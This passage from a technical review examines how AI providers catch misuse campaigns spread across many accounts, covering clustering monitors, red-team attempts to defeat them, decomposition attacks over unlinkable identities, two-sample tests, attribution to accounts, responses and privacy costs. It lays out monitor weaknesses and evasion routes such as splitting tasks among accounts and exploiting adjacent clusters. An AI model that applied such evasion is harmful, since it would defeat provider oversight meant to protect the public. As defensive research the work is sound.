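2. The monitor embeds the request together with its conversation and compares the embedding with the centres of the existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and ranks them by score.
4. If the new request has a high score, or several related conversations have moderate scores that add up to enough, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the request.

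The monitor is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every stored conversation, and it rarely calls the language model. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic, inserting attack conversations at random among benign ones recorded from coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so a caught campaign may already have made some progress.

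| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

The paper reports that the advantage narrows as background traffic grows. These figures do not show the narrowing clearly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. A large service would also have far more background traffic than the simulation.

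Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but longer conversations stopped raising the rate of flags after the first few thousand tokens.

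The testers also found two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters and to show the language model only the most suspicious evidence. A determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence, so they do not claim to have solved the problem.

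### What happens when the accounts cannot be linked

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what any such monitor can achieve when an attacker divides a task among accounts that the provider cannot connect. They assume that ordinary users also ask for each part of the task and that the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the provider's records look the same whether one person collected all the answers or several strangers each collected one.

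The researchers found that the outcome depends partly on how ordinary users behave. If benign requests for the same parts come from established accounts, the attacker's new accounts stand out. If many benign users are new too, stronger protection means refusing more of their requests. But even in the first case, the defense fails when attackers can keep retrying and learn from each refusal. The researchers tested ten monitoring policies, including an adaptation of the clustering design, and none stopped the attacks while keeping refusals of benign requests within the chosen limits.

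A two-sample test has the same limitation, because it works from the same queries. It might detect that requests for the parts had become more common, but not that one person was collecting the answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

### Which detector suits which campaign

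Nobody appears to have run a two-sample test and the clustering monitor on the same traffic. The closest comparison is Khilar's WildChat experiments, which tested MMD alongside several account-based methods. Tests that examined accounts separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns built from generated maths questions, while MMD caught most of them and the group-based two-scale test caught nearly all. Some of that difference came from calibration. When Khilar set the thresholds afterwards to give each test a 1% false-alarm rate, MMD caught 58%, the two-scale test caught 80%, and another test that looked at the whole window caught 70%.

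The best method depends on the shape of the campaign. Suppose, for example, that 1,500 benign queries fall evenly into 300 clusters, so that the number in each is about five, with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

In the first campaign, 15 queries in the window (1%) are copies of one prompt. They all fall in the same cluster and raise its count from 5 to about 20, nearly seven standard deviations above normal, so checking each cluster separately will reveal the increase. A wide-kernel test mainly compares one half of the embedding space with the other, and the copies raise the count in one half from 750 to 757.5, or 0.4 standard deviations. A narrow kernel does better, but it adds up the chance variation in all 300 clusters, so the signal is still only about 1.8 standard deviations.

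The second campaign supplies 150 queries (10%), spread evenly over 150 clusters that share a style. Each of those clusters rises from 5 queries to 5.5, too small a change to notice, but their total rises from 750 to 825, an increase of nearly four standard deviations. The wide-kernel test therefore detects this campaign easily, while a search for unusual clusters misses it.

The clustering monitor also relies on suspicion scores. An extraction prompt about data analysis would probably get a low score, so its cluster might grow for weeks before anyone reviews it. The two-sample test doesn't require a definition of misuse, so it is better suited to detecting extraction but also more likely to flag harmless changes. The next table combines the experimental results with this reasoning.

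| Detector | What it needs | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-query classifier | Examples or a definition of misuse | Openly harmful prompts | Queries that look harmless alone |
| Payment, network and timing links | Account and connection records | Accounts that share equipment or software, whatever they ask | Accounts that the operators keep separate |
| Memory for each account | Stable accounts and suspicion scores | A harmful task spread over one user's conversations | A task divided among many accounts |
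| Clustering across accounts | Suspicion scores and stored prompts from many users | A few similar, mildly suspicious prompts | Ordinary-looking queries and campaigns on many subjects |
| Two-sample test | A clean, current reference | A broad change in topic or style | Small campaigns and relayed questions |

The methods fail in different ways, so a provider has good reason to combine them. But acting whenever any one of them raises an alarm would also combine their false alarms. It is safer to use the two-sample test to decide which traffic to study more closely, then look for independent evidence in the account records.

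### From a flagged window to particular accounts

As Liu and colleagues point out, their test flags a window without labelling the queries in it. Rabanser and colleagues treated finding the examples responsible for a shift as a separate task after detection. With MMD, the provider can start from the witness function described earlier. For a query *t*, it is

*w*(*t*) = average similarity of *t* to the window − average similarity of *t* to the reference

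Squared MMD is the average of *w* over the window minus its average over the reference, apart from a small correction for each query's similarity to itself. Each window query therefore contributes in proportion to its value of *w*, so the provider can rank the queries by *w*.

In the earlier example, two campaign queries have an average similarity of 0.90 and all other pairs 0.40. If the campaign makes up 5% of the window, a campaign query's average similarity to the window is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.425. Its average similarity to the reference is 0.40, so *w* is 0.025. For a benign query, *w* is about zero. If similarities vary by about 0.1 from pair to pair, chance moves *w* by about 0.004 when both samples contain 1,500 queries. The campaign queries would therefore have the highest *w*.

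When campaign queries make up 1% of the window, *w* falls to 0.005 for the 15 campaign queries, and about 125 benign queries would score higher than a typical campaign query. A larger window would help, as it does with detection.

The ranking identifies a kind of query, which innocent people may also send. In the first counting example, all 145 data-analysis requests would rank about equally high, although only 50 came from the campaign.

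The hidden-state test in *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* finds features that could also help an analyst. Reading the prompts that score highest on those features could show, for example, that they all wrap a request in an elaborate story. That might reveal the attacker's method faster than a list of similar queries would, but the analyst would still have to judge what the prompts are for.

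Grouping the high-ranking queries by account can narrow the search. An ordinary account with 30 queries would make about three requests for data analysis, so an account with 20 such requests would stand out. The provider should confirm that an account is unusual on queries that arrive later, for the same reason that it cannot train a kernel on the queries it tests. It also needs a strict threshold, because it is testing many accounts.

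Small accounts are much harder to judge because people tend to stay on one subject. If one user in ten spends the day on data analysis, then out of 100,000 innocent accounts with four queries each, 10,000 would send only data analysis queries. If each query instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of being about data analysis, only about 10 of those accounts would do so.

A provider can use a few confirmed campaign accounts to find the others. When the two-scale test fired in Khilar's experiments, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Starting from 30% of the campaign's accounts, a search for others that deviated from benign traffic in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. That search was given the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen afterwards, so a provider would probably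 do worse. A provider could also use timing and payment records to find accounts linked to the confirmed ones.

The provider can also run an experiment. Khilar proposes delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second. If one program uses several accounts in turn, a delay on one account will also delay the next request on another. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how likely such a pattern would be by chance. Some innocent customers would get slightly slower answers.

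### How to respond

An alarm on mixed traffic justifies only an investigation. If a campaign supplies 10% of a 1,500-query window, the other 1,350 queries are benign. At the 20 false alarms a day calculated earlier, a provider that blocked every flagged window would also block about 30,000 benign queries a day from windows with no campaign in them.

Stronger evidence about an account can justify a stronger response. The provider might first lower the account's usage limit or ask for proof of identity, since it can easily undo either step. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators of fraudulent accounts most often exploited. Honest students and researchers who use these routes now also face the extra checks.

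Another response is to change the answers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for customers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined defences of this type and found that whether one counts as effective depends on the attacker it is meant to stop. They describe an attacker by how many queries it can send, how much data of its own it has, and how it can interact with the model. A defence tested only against a weak attacker can give a false sense of security. Wrongly suspected users may also never learn why their answers are poor, and so be unable to complain.

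Closing accounts is the most severe response. According to figures Khilar cites, classifiers now lead to bans on tens of thousands of extraction accounts, often within two hours of an account joining a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to all accounts, a service with a million users could wrongly ban up to 1,000 of them. Closing accounts one by one may also achieve little, because proxy networks replace the accounts they lose.

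An immediate ban also shows the attacker what the provider can detect. The provider could wait until it has identified more of the network and then close all the accounts together, but the extraction would continue while it waited. At the peak of the campaign attributed to Alibaba, each day of waiting would have allowed nearly three million more exchanges. Waiting is harder to justify with a jailbreak campaign, where one success may be enough.

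Researchers are among the people most likely to be harmed by a false alarm. They run standard sets of maths problems, which can look just like extraction. They may also study jailbreaks by sending hundreds of variants of one prompt, which is the pattern the clustering monitor is designed to detect. Providers could let researchers register such work beforehand and then compare their queries with a separate reference, but this would give attackers a reason to pose as researchers.

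New users who write in another language may also trigger alarms, as in the example of a launch in Japan. The witness function would then rank their queries highest, even though their language is not evidence of misuse. A provider can measure false alarms separately for each language before letting an alarm affect anyone's account, and it can offer quick appeals to people whose accounts it restricts.

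### The privacy cost

Every method that examines queries has to keep some record of what people asked. A two-sample test can raise an alarm using only embeddings of the queries, or only running averages if it uses the random-feature approximation. But an analyst needs the individual queries to find out what caused the alarm, and the provider can retest by account only if it knows who sent each query. Embeddings also aren't anonymous, since they preserve much of a query's meaning.

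The other detectors store different data. Per-account memory keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, which may include questions about health, crime or politics that the user would least want a stranger to read. The clustering monitor keeps whole conversations from many accounts. Timing analysis has the considerable advantage of needing no text, but it still records when each person uses the service.

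A provider could show its analysts only summaries of clusters, but these can also reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies this problem and reproduces a summarisation prompt that contains an instruction to be specific because "specificity is necessary for monitoring". More specific summaries can reveal more about people in small clusters.

A provider can reduce the risk by deleting text sooner than embeddings, limiting who can read flagged conversations, and logging each time someone reads them. But early deletion makes slow campaigns harder to investigate, and a frozen reference is useful only if the provider keeps it for months.
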